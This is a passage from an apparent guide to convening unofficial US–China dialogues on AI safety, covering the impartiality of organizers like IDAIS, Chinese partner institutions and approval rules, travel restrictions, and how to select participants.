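The doubters include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI research poses no existential threat. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bengio and Tegmark, but not LeCun or Mitchell, among the signatories of IDAIS statements.

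Nineteen people signed the first statement. If one in five qualified experts rejected its claim about existential risk, and the organizers had picked nineteen experts at random, the chance that all of them would accept the claim would be 0.8^19, or about 1.4 percent. The one-in-five figure is invented, but any substantial share of doubters leads to the same conclusion. Either the organizers chose people who already agreed, the meeting changed minds, or some participants left without signing.

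IDAIS publishes the names of signatories but not a full list of the people it invited, so outsiders cannot tell whether doubters were left out or attended and declined to sign. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the 2025 meeting, is listed among the prominent attendees but not among the signatories. This may only be because directors of state-backed laboratories avoid joint statements. If doubters did attend and decline to sign, IDAIS was more open than its lists make it look.

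The signatories also include people with good commercial reasons to resist limits on AI. The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which recommended prohibiting AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that can help build weapons of mass destruction. Their signatures are better evidence of wide concern than those of campaigners such as Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and signed in Shanghai. They also weaken the charge that the organizers invite only their friends, though a company may sign a general statement because doing so commits it to little.

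An organizer's choice of subject is harder to defend as neutral. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before its dialogue on governing AI. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. An organizer who names a series "Dialogues on AI Safety" has also put safety first, before inviting anyone.

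The usual defense of a narrow agenda, that no meeting can cover everything and others can discuss capacity-building, is fair if the group's conclusions are equally narrow. The first IDAIS statement went further than its agenda. Its signatories called for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Both measures have drawbacks for people who want cheap AI to be widely available, and the agenda gave little room to those people's concerns.

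### Safety as containment

The reaction of Chinese officials and newspapers in September 2026 showed that Beijing can take an American appeal for AI safety as a Cold War script. On September 12, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that in the same essay he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. Amodei thought that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and also that a slowdown would need China's cooperation.

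After Anthropic's CEO called for curbs on China's AI development, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times conceded that the CEO's essay might look like a rational statement about safety but called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

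China Daily, another state newspaper, made a more useful criticism because it objected to who writes the rules, which a convener can do something about. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper saw the plan as a way to blunt China's advance, win favorable policy at home and keep investors interested. It compared the companies backing the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Yet it also supported the planned official talks on AI safety and wanted the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

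All these critics were attacking the head of an American company, who had combined a safety proposal with a proposal to restrict China. IDAIS has not asked for chip controls in any of the four statements. It has some connection with the company, because an Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, signed in Venice and Shanghai. His signature does not commit his employer, but a suspicious reader in Beijing could attach great importance to it. Sixteen Chinese scientific societies, quoted in CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, objected to "exclusive 'small circles'" after a US-based conference refused papers from some Chinese scholars because of US sanctions. That phrase could describe any invitation-only dialogue, but IDAIS is a much less obvious target because Chinese scientists have been among its conveners from the start.

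A more serious version of the containment charge still applies despite these differences, because some safety measures favor the country that is ahead. If American laboratories led by eight months and both countries stopped training larger models for a year, the Americans would still lead by eight months when training resumed, and the Chinese would have lost a year in which they might have caught up. A Chinese official may think the pause is meant to preserve that lead, even if a scientist who supports it out of fear of extinction considers the lead a side effect.

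Plan A is a proposal for a US–China deal under which the countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Its supporters cite arms control as a precedent. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel answers that China is now racing for nuclear parity and does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind. Kimmel expects China to think the same way about AI.

A convener who favors a pause may unintentionally favor one country, because a pause would disadvantage the other more. The same is true of any measure that burdens the two countries unequally. Restrictions on open-source models may have this effect, since China has promoted itself as a leader of open-source AI. Reporting failed safety tests need not favor either country, if both have tests that fail and report them in equal detail. An organizer can reduce the problem by asking, for each measure on the agenda,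 which country would be better off if both adopted it, and by setting aside time in the meeting to discuss that question.

### American critics and the former negotiators

A convener who wants AI development to slow takes a position in an argument among Americans as well as one between countries. KPBS reported that President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), Dylan Welch notes that Trump has nevertheless set up a nominally voluntary review of AI models before release.

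Other critics accept that the risks are real but distrust the talks. Kimmel cites unnamed hawks who argue that China gains from long negotiations because they postpone any change to the status quo. These hawks also say that Beijing has been slow to enforce earlier cyber and trade commitments, and that terms such as "secure and controllable" may mean protecting users in one country and protecting domestic technology in the other. Kimmel considers these fair points but thinks there are still many subjects on which cooperation would help both countries. The objection about delay is weaker for unofficial meetings, because no government has to postpone anything while scientists talk. The warning about terms applies just as much to these meetings, since a joint statement can hide a disagreement about what "safety" means.

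Kimmel's 2026 poll gives some support to the charge of naivety. Kimmel polled people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and people active in Track II work on AI safety. Both groups rated twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that talks would make meaningful progress) and on value for reducing serious risks. They broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The participants in official dialogues gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic and also saw the topics as more urgent.

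The negotiators have reasons to be cautious. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 the two countries promised not to support the theft of trade secrets when the intent was commercial advantage, and that neither trusted the other to judge intent. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call on an emergency telephone link. These memories may lead negotiators to underrate a new subject, while people who spend their weekends with friendly Chinese scientists may overrate it. The poll cannot settle which group is right. Kimmel conducted the research at GovAI, an AI governance institute that also receives money from Open Philanthropy, so the unflattering comparison did not come from an opponent of the AI safety field.

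The topics that scored best in the poll on value and feasibility together were AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. All of them concern what people might do with AI or nuclear weapons. They do not include the guide's main concern, an advanced system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. IDAIS has also covered weapons and cyberattacks, but the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is closer to the top-scoring topics because it has worked on the military and on non-state actors. A convener who cares most about loss of control may be putting the hardest subject first.

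Some Americans may also suspect the organizers of seeking influence. In Beijing the scientists agreed on their statement after a day of discussion. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, who responded with enthusiasm, according to IDAIS. They did much the same in Shanghai, and in Venice they presented their proposals to a group of policymakers. People from the organizing groups also signed at each meeting, including four Safe AI Forum staff members in Venice. An organization that guides a discussion, signs its conclusion and then takes it to governments is advocating as well as facilitating. Critics in either country may judge the whole meeting by the advocacy, even though the statements are public and there is nothing improper about scientists telling officials what worries them.

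Guest and colleagues foresaw that Americans might accuse participants of consorting with adversaries or conducting foreign policy without permission. They thought explaining the value of dialogue would often be enough, since a catastrophe would hurt everyone. But people who don't expect a catastrophe need a different reason. The former officials quoted by Chow stressed the chance to learn about China's AI, which may win over a skeptic in Washington but would alarm one in Beijing. An organizer would do better to give the same reason in both capitals, such as avoiding a false alarm after an accident.

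### What AI-risk organizations can offer

The best argument for having these organizations convene the meetings is that leading scientists accept their invitations. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have all signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), as has Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. A foreign-policy institute might attract diplomats like Fu but not the scientists. Organizers with technical knowledge can also notice when a reassuring claim about a model is wrong.

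Scientific authority does not make a convener impartial. A famous scientist who has publicly warned about extinction can intimidate a junior engineer who disagrees, even when speaking calmly. The remedy is to have the scientists issue the invitations and answer technical questions, while someone less committed to a view on extinction risk chairs the sessions.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which supports IDAIS, likens it to the Pugwash conferences and credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several later agreements. The comparison is apt in one respect, since Pugwash's conveners had strong opinions and still brought useful people together. The article counts for less as a recommendation of IDAIS because Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, collaborated on the Venice meeting, and the institute's president signed the meeting's statement.

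AI-risk organizations also have the advantage of holding their views openly. Anyone who looks up the Safe AI Forum can see its purpose, whereas a participant might sit through several sessions before discovering what a supposedly neutral professional wanted. AI-risk organizations therefore do well on the standard of disclosure that suits an expert workshop. Disclosure helps participants allow for the convener's opinion, but it cannot make up for the absence of people who were never invited.

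A defender can reply that doubters have little to contribute because experts on both sides are already worried. There is evidence of such worry on the Chinese side. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese standards and internet regulators have said AI may develop beyond human control and needs monitoring. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who points to a Chinese technical committee's frank public assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told NPR that Chinese participants had begun to say AI was too important not to discuss, even though they felt behind.

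Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes the opposite view, that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that China seems content to stay one or two years behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons, which would be reckless if the leading country might suddenly pull far ahead. This inference is shaky, because a shortage of chips may leave China no choice but to follow, and a planner's strategy does not reveal what a professor at Tsinghua believes. But it does expose a weakness in the argument from shared concern, since the Chinese scientists who attend IDAIS may be sincere but unrepresentative of the people who decide Chinese policy. According to the NPR story that quotes Shanahan, US officials tend to focus on cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while Chinese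 officials tend to focus on the stability of their regime and on making their own hardware.

IDAIS is not the only possible channel, which bears on the remaining claim that nobody is better placed to convene these meetings. Kimmel cites a count of twelve unofficial AI safety dialogues between China and the West, made by Concordia AI, a Chinese organization whose founder signed the Shanghai statement. Different kinds of convener also seem to reach different people. The Shaikh Group persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to send people to Geneva, but the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away. IDAIS later obtained a signature from ByteDance's head of research.

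The evidence suggests that a Western AI-risk organization can be impartial between the two countries if it shares control with Chinese partners and watches for measures that favor whichever country is ahead in AI. It is a good choice to convene a meeting on how to detect or contain a dangerous system, but a poor one for a meeting on how likely such a system is, unless it brings in skeptics and lets someone else chair. The Shaikh Group or a similar body would be better suited to convene a meeting on likelihood, if it could find technical advisers who disagree with one another.

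### Five questions for an outsider

Someone deciding whether to attend, fund or believe a dialogue can learn a good deal from five questions.

1. Who funds it, and would any of the funders be disappointed by a particular conclusion?
2. Who sets the agenda, and can participants add a topic that the organizers would rather leave out?
3. Who can veto an invitation, a topic or a public statement? A partner who can only advise has much less control than one who can refuse.
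4. Did the organizers invite people who doubt the main premise? One lonely skeptic is a weak answer, since she may spend the meeting defending herself.
5. Would the organizers publish a null result, such as a finding that the experts could not agree or that a feared risk looked smaller after discussion?

The table applies these questions to IDAIS and to the two Geneva meetings.

| Question | IDAIS, 2023–2025 | Geneva meetings, 2023 |
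|---|---|---|
| Who funds it? | Open Philanthropy and the Packard Foundation have published grants. A full list of donors, and what the Chinese hosts paid, are not public. | Not public. |
| Who sets the agenda? | The organizers describe the topics afterwards. How they and the scientists who convene the meetings choose them is not public. | The Shaikh Group described its aim. Who chose the topics is not public. |
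| Who can veto? | Not public. Chinese institutions were partners in Shanghai. | Not public. US, UK and Chinese officials knew of the meetings, according to a negotiator who was there. |
| Were doubters invited? | Names of signatories are public. Invitations and refusals to sign are not. | Some participating organizations are public. Individual names and their views are not. |
| Would a null result appear? | No published policy. All four meetings ended in a consensus statement. | No published policy. The meetings became public through the press, months later. |

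IDAIS looks more transparent than the Geneva dialogue, and it is more transparent about its funding. The Geneva column has more gaps partly because the organizers promised privacy, so the gaps are not evidence of bias. That promise may have led some companies to attend that would never have agreed to be listed publicly. Organizers of a private dialogue could still answer most of the questions without identifying participants, by naming the funders, stating who holds a veto and reporting how many participants had publicly doubted the premise.

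The four consensus statements are hard to interpret because IDAIS never promised to report failures to agree. The scientists may have agreed every time, but readers can't tell. IDAIS could make the next statement more convincing by promising before the meeting to publish the main disagreements whatever happens, and by including with the list of signatories the number of attendees who chose not to sign.

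## Working with Chinese co-conveners and host institutions

A Western convener of a US–China dialogue usually needs a Chinese partner, and giving that partner a real say can make the dialogue more even-handed. A foreign nonprofit without a registered office in China is not allowed to run an event there alone, and a Chinese university needs approval from higher authorities to host an international conference. A local partner also makes the meeting respectable. A professor in Beijing can more easily justify accepting an invitation from Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, than one from a foreign charity he has never heard of.

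The right partner also makes it easier to reach officials. Geoffrey Hinton went to Shanghai in July 2025 for the fourth IDAIS meeting and the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he and Yao were in a small group that met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. A small foreign nonprofit probably could not have arranged that meeting by itself.

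In return, the partner takes some of the control. How much depends on who the partner is and what Chinese rules require it to do.

### The main partners

Published profiles of China's AI safety bodies mostly cover people and activities, so outsiders can find out who leads these bodies far more easily than who funds them. A convener should ask a prospective partner how it is registered, who funds it and which ministry or city supervises it.

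The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was the partner for IDAIS-Beijing in March 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes BAAI as a government-backed research center. Guest also co-wrote the organizers' guide. BAAI's founding chairman and its then chairman both took part, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

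A year later the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organizations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by the same three authors, notes that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact but leaves unclear what is allowed when the subject is technical. An American convener would now want a lawyer's opinion before paying BAAI's costs or sharing test code with it, and some participants' employers would say no.

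The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute was the IDAIS partner in Shanghai. Yao is its dean, and FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists him as dean of Tsinghua University's computer science institute and AI college. Since he is one of the four scientists who convene IDAIS, the Western organizers can settle many matters with one person they already trust. The drawback is that he shares their alarm about AI. He told the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".

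Tsinghua has two other relevant institutes. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings' partner. Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, leads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Tsinghua's priorities follow national aims, and Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials.

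The security center is the natural partner for a discussion among strategists but may be less useful for one among engineers. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complained that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI came from foreign policy or the military, and few from science or industry. Sun is a fellow at the center, so this was partly a criticism of his own circle. Yao's institutes are better placed to fill that gap.

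Concordia AI, based in Beijing, is the partner with the most experience explaining each side to the other. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found only two dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that were mainly about the safety of the most advanced AI systems. Concordia is not listed as a founder of China's official safety network, but it has written a risk-management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with both Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups.

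That official network is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. It started in February 2025, and its founders include BAAI, Qi Zhi and Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number and apparently had no staff or budget of its own. In July 2025, an official of the state planning agency said publicly that the founders had government support.

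CnAISDA has since become more active. In July 2026 it ran a closed-door evening in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes the association as "representing China". A government safety institute abroad might want a partner with that role, but the convener of an unofficial workshop should probably choose a different one.

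### Approval for the meeting

The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued China's basic rule on international conferences, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' conference funding rules. Ministries and universities apply it through their own rules. An undated university copy of the Education Ministry's implementing rules sets out two levels of approval and forbids universities to approve conferences themselves. Changzhou University's conference rules (2025) still cite the ministry's 2006 implementing rules as their basis.

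The State Council must approve the largest conferences, which in the social sciences means at least 100 foreign guests or 400 people in all. It must also approve meetings of any size on China's core interests or a major sensitive question. The Education Ministry can approve most others, but it must consult the Foreign Ministry or another ministry in writing if the topic is sensitive or ideological, or if the guests include Western legislators, embassy staff or foreign journalists. A 20-person workshop on military AI could therefore need more signatures than a 200-person conference on computer vision.

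At Tsinghua University, for example, departments may not announce, promise or hold an international meeting until it has been approved, under a procedure that dates from the pandemic. The host declares the guest list with nationalities and jobs, a timed agenda, the chair, the funding sources and any overseas organization involved. An ordinary application must reach the authorities above the university at least three months before the planned announcement, and a sensitive one at least four.

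Suppose a Tsinghua institute wants to send invitations on 1 March for a June workshop on military AI. Its application has to reach the university's international office by mid-October and those authorities by 1 November. The workshop should also be in the annual plan, which is due in September under the ministry's rules. The organizers therefore need to have the idea for the workshop nine months ahead and know most of the guests seven months ahead.

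Under Tsinghua's procedure for changes, a workshop's approved title and topics cannot change, and a new date or size needs a fresh application two months ahead. A facilitator who likes to rebuild the agenda after talking to participants should have those conversations before the host applies, or ask for topics broad enough to leave room for changes.

The rules differ from place to place. Tsinghua's procedure covers any meeting with people from two or more countries, and Peking University's conference rules (2022) treat bilateral meetings the same way. Jiangsu province's definition of an international conference exempts meetings between China and one other country. A strictly US–China workshop in Nanjing might therefore avoid the full procedure, but adding a participant from a third country, such as Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, would end the exemption. Learned societies have a separate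 route. A China Association for Science and Technology notice (2023) allows applications one month ahead for meetings the association can approve itself. BAAI and Qi Zhi are not university departments, so a convener has to ask them which authority would handle their application.

Approval also affects confidentiality. Organizers at Tsinghua sign an undertaking to vet participants and papers, follow what delegates say during the meeting, and report any leak of secrets or sensitive content to the university. The duty to report still applies when a meeting uses the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. The convener should find out whether the organizers have such a duty and tell the foreign guests before they travel.

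### The law on foreign nonprofits

A separate law, in effect since January 2017, governs overseas non-governmental organizations (NGOs). NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities* names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the law's main drafter. Under Article 9, in ChinaFile's bilingual text, an overseas NGO must register an office or file papers for a temporary activity before it may operate in mainland China or fund any organization or person to act there for it.

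An overseas NGO needs a Chinese partner to run a temporary activity. Article 16 of the law, as translated in China Development Brief's *English Translation of China's New Law on Overseas NGOs*, limits the choice to state authorities, mass organizations, public institutions and social organizations, so an ordinary company does not qualify. A filing lasts at most a year, though ChinaFile found in 2019 that a fair number of NGOs had filed again.

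It is less certain whether a two-day workshop counts as a temporary activity. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* says it is unclear whether short meetings need registration. If an overseas NGO attends or sponsors an approved conference, Tsinghua cautiously requires the host to complete the filing and submit the confirmation letter two to three weeks beforehand.

A university may have an easier time than a nonprofit. Foreign schools and academic organizations are exempt from China's foreign NGO law, according to the Wikipedia entry *Law on Administration of Foreign NGOs' Activities within China*, but a university would need to confirm this with a lawyer before skipping the filing. If that is right, Oxford could work with Tsinghua under the rules for academic exchange, while the Safe AI Forum would need a qualifying partner before paying any workshop costs.

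### Permission to travel

Holding the meeting outside China avoids most of this paperwork, but some Chinese experts need permission to leave. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, says Beijing has for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. State firms also keep their senior executives' passports. The report's unnamed sources said leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval too.

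By September, some of China's top AI talent also needed approval for their spouses and children to travel, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that might threaten industrial or technological security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). An engineer who might discuss unpublished safety tests with Americans has good reason to wonder whether an official would consider that a breach.

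These controls have not stopped everyone. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported on 3 June that Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang both went to London for the fifth IDAIS meeting. That meeting also ended in a signed statement. But famous professors with long foreign careers are the most likely to get permission. A convener who wants working engineers from Chinese companies has a better chance of meeting them in Shanghai than in London.

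### Dividing the work

Two organizations can share control of a dialogue by deciding everything together or by taking turns running it. A Western convener can also keep control and invite Chinese experts as individuals.

The July 2025 workshop on early warning was formally a joint effort, since three of its six hosts were Chinese. IDAIS meetings have moved between Europe and China, but control of the series has alternated less clearly. The Safe AI Forum or its parent FAR.AI has organized all five meetings, and no Chinese institution co-hosted the one in London. The table sets out what each side gains and gives up.

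| Decision | Joint control | Alternating control | Western-only control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Neither side can pack the meeting, but a cautious host can block an outspoken guest. | The home side gets its preferred guests. The visitors wait for their turn. | The convener chooses freely but may miss people it doesn't know or who can't travel. |
| Agenda | Both sides' concerns get time. Topics either side fears may disappear. | Each side can raise what the other avoids, at the price of continuity. | The agenda is coherent, and Chinese participants have little reason to defend it. |
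| Chair | Two chairs reassure both delegations but need to rehearse. | The visitors depend on the home chair's fairness. | One style throughout. The Chinese side gives up its say over who speaks. |
| Venue | Both must accept it, which often means a third country. | Each side bears the other's visa and security rules in turn. | Westerners travel easily. Chinese experts carry the risk of refusal. |
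| Money | Neither side can end the series by withdrawing, but the accounts are harder. | Hospitality evens out over two meetings. | The Chinese side saves money and loses influence. |
| Press | One agreed announcement, usually slow and bland. | The home side's version comes out first. | Fast publicity, which may embarrass Chinese guests at home. |
| Final text | Each side can refuse it. | The home side tends to hold the pen. | The convener gets a clearer text that Beijing can more easily dismiss. |

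For a new series, joint control of invitations, the agenda and the final text is worth the delay it causes, because those decisions determine whose concerns the group can discuss. The two sides can take turns making the other decisions.

The two organizers have to agree between themselves on how many people each can invite, since Peking University's guide for conference hosts permits as many as five Chinese participants for every foreign one. For a workshop with 24 places, each organizer could fill ten, and the last four could go to people neither would have picked first, such as skeptics about AI risk. Each could also reject two of the other's choices without giving a reason. This would let a host turn away someone whose presence would cause the application to fail, but not change most of the guest list.

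A Western convener should expect a host to push for its own topics, and shouldn't take that as bad faith. Peking University's rules require hosts to keep the Chinese side in the lead, and the science association urges its members to set topics that strengthen China's voice in world science. The simplest solution is to let each organizer write half the sessions and to have both read the agenda in both languages before the application is submitted.

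The chair's nationality can be useful. A Chinese chair can interrupt a long-winded Chinese official more easily than an American can, and an American chair can more easily interrupt a retired American general. The two chairs can divide the sessions accordingly.

Meeting in a third country makes it easier to choose a venue, though the convener still has to get people there. I-AIIG held a closed-door workshop in Geneva in July 2025 with the universities of Geneva and Zurich and a technical standards group. According to I-AIIG's *Global AI Safety Closed-Door Workshop Successfully Held in Geneva* (2025), more than twenty scholars and experts took part, from China, several European countries, Canada and elsewhere. The report does not list the United States among the countries represented, so the workshop is a model for hosting in a third country but not for a US–China exchange.

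Under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' rules, its institutes must share costs by international custom or by reciprocal hospitality. In practice, each side can pay its own fares while the host pays for rooms and meals. A Western nonprofit needs the NGO filing before it can cover the host's costs in China.

Inviting foreign reporters makes a university's application harder, so it is better for the organizers to agree on an announcement in both languages and release both versions at the same time after the workshop.

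### Hosts with ties to the state

An American critic could object that a meeting hosted by a Chinese state university is unofficial in name only. The host needs government approval and has signed a promise to report sensitive remarks, and its senior figures advise China's leaders. Americans who think they are talking to independent scholars may be talking indirectly to the Chinese government.

Supporters of these hosts reply, with good reason, that a body without ties to the state could not get the meeting approved, bring the leading scientists or reach the officials who might use the results. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main ways that policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Xue Lan's opinion, for example, counts in Beijing because of the same ties that make a hawk in Washington distrust him as a host.

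A body outside the official network can assemble senior people, as Concordia AI did in July 2024. By its own account, its forum brought Bengio together with the directors of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory. But the forum was part of a conference that the Chinese premier attends, and Concordia AI works with the Shanghai laboratory, which is state-backed. Concordia AI needed less official status of its own because the conference already had it.

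A host's access to officials is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because officials may read a proposal without adopting it. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly to gain a place in international discussions, and that people worried about catastrophe remain a minority in Chinese AI policy.

On balance, the host's ties are acceptable if everyone knows about them. The damage comes when an American participant speaks as freely as she would at a private seminar and later learns that the host had a duty to report. Had she known, she might still have come but said slightly less.

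Host rules can create an imbalance between the two sides that disclosure doesn't correct. Under a Peking University school's procedure (2019), hosts should not normally invite serving foreign officials or military officers, and need special approval for exceptions. The procedure has no matching limit on ordinary Chinese officials, so a Track 1.5 meeting there could easily have officials on only one side. The convener should insist on equal numbers of officials from each side, even if that means inviting none.

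### Warning signs

Late changes to the guest list are the hardest sign to interpret. An engineer may drop out two days before the meeting because his employer refused permission, and the host may be as annoyed as anyone. The choice of replacement is more informative. The host is probably coping with a refusal if another engineer takes the seat, but if three policy officials replace three engineers, somebody has changed the purpose of the meeting.

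When officials appear at a workshop without notice, their junior colleagues will stop speaking freely. The organizers can agree with the host in advance that an unannounced official may join the dinner but not the sessions. The host can then cite this rule when a ministry calls, which is easier than refusing on its own account.

A host may also remove a topic from the agenda because the authorities objected, because it fears they will, or because it never liked the topic. The convener can ask to see the application as filed and compare it with the agreed agenda. If export controls, for example, are missing, the convener can ask whether the group may discuss them under a broader heading that the authorities did approve. If not, and the workshop makes little sense without the topic, the organizers should move the meeting abroad or postpone it.

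Western conveners, like any others, can use a host institution only for its name. Such a partner receives the guest list and agenda when the participants do, supplies a room and a welcoming speech, and has never refused anything. A Chinese participant will notice this quickly. The convener can check by asking which decision the partner changed. If nobody can think of one, the partner is acting only as a host, not as a co-convener.

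## Inviting participants and setting ground rules

Once the organizers have agreed who controls what, they need a question for the meeting, because the question largely determines who should come. A good question is narrow enough for the experts to answer and acceptable to people who expect different answers. "How can the world prevent an AI catastrophe?" meets neither condition. "Which AI incidents, if any, should a laboratory report to experts in the other country, and how soon?" is better, partly because "if any" makes it acceptable to someone who thinks such reports are a bad idea.

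The facilitator then interviews the candidates one at a time. An engineer is unlikely to admit doubts about her government's position in front of a colleague who advises that government, and the facilitator can also learn in private where members of the same delegation disagree. The facilitator can ask which subjects the engineer's employer has ruled out, what she wants to hear from the other side, and what evidence would change her mind. Asking about evidence is a fairer test than asking what she believes, since both alarmed and relaxed experts can pass it. The facilitator should say at the start that the interview is not an invitation to the workshop.

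### Choosing people

Kelman wanted participants with political influence, and he described those he chose in an essay for the journal issue *Pioneers in Peace Psychology* (Wessells, McKay and Roe, eds., 2010). His Israeli and Palestinian participants included members of parliament, former ministers and army officers, journalists, and academics who also wrote for newspapers. Almost none were serving officials. He looked for people near the political center of their own society who would still explore a negotiated solution and sit with the other side as equals.

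Kelman wanted workshop participants who could explore ideas freely and pass them on to people able to use them, but these aims conflicted. Current officials could apply what they learned at once, but they had positions to defend and were less free to explore. People far from power were freer, but their ideas were less likely to reach anyone who could use them. As a compromise, Kelman invited influential people who held no office, but some later took official roles. After official Arab–Israeli negotiations opened in 1991, four of the six Palestinian members of his continuing workshop joined the negotiating team. Several Israeli members took high positions when the Labor party came to power a year later. Some members left the group, which spent much of its meetings in 1992 and 1993 discussing the overlap between the workshop and the official negotiations. Participants in a dialogue about AI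 can save some of that time by agreeing at the outset that a member who joins a government will step down and suggest a successor.

Kelman also invited a few people who were not yet influential, such as graduate students planning political careers (Demirdöğen, 2011, *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*). In the AI field, the equivalent is a doctoral student who may run a safety team in a few years.

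Senior participants in a technical dialogue are often less candid than junior ones. The director of a laboratory can change its policies but may hear every question as a criticism of it. The engineer who ran the tests knows more about what went wrong, but will probably say less about it with the director present. Organizers can invite both kinds of people, as long as they come from different institutions.

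AI-risk organizations tend to invite people who already share their concern, so they have to seek out skeptics. Guest and colleagues list several traits that make a participant constructive, including a habit of following the meeting's norms and a willingness to look beyond official positions, and skeptics can have both. It is best to invite at least one skeptic from each country, because otherwise doubt about AI risk may look like one delegation's position.

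A workshop series also needs a policy on turnover. Steady membership builds trust, but Kelman worried about groups becoming too close, because members who seemed allied with the other side lost credibility at home. He wanted the coalition between the two sides to stay uneasy. A 16-person group could replace its four longest-serving members before each meeting. Twelve people would then know the rules from experience, and each newcomer would serve for four meetings.

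Kelman usually had three to six people from each side and two to four facilitators, so 16 experts is a large group by his standards. A two-day meeting has perhaps ten hours of discussion. If the facilitators use two of them, each of 16 experts can speak for half an hour, or each of eight for an hour. A technical question may need the extra specialties, but organizers should not invite someone just because a sponsor knows them.

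### Third countries and the venue

Guest and colleagues generally favor inviting experts from other countries, partly because their presence makes the meeting look less like a contest between two powers. But most countries with many AI experts are American allies. In the count they cite of the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear US ally. If a workshop had six Americans, six Chinese and four experts from Britain, Canada, France and Japan, Beijing might see ten participants on the American side and six on its own.

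Third-country participants help most when the question also concerns their countries, for example when other governments would have to join an incident-reporting system. They help less when Chinese and American engineers want to speak frankly about their own laboratories, because each additional participant might repeat what was said. In that case, a British expert could present evidence at one session and then leave.

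The venue affects the facilitator's authority. Kelman liked universities because the third party "owned" the setting, which gave it some right to say how people should behave there. A facilitator working in one delegation's building has less right to do so. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. They also advise checking flights and visas, and choosing somewhere participants can eat together.

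### Kelman's ground rules

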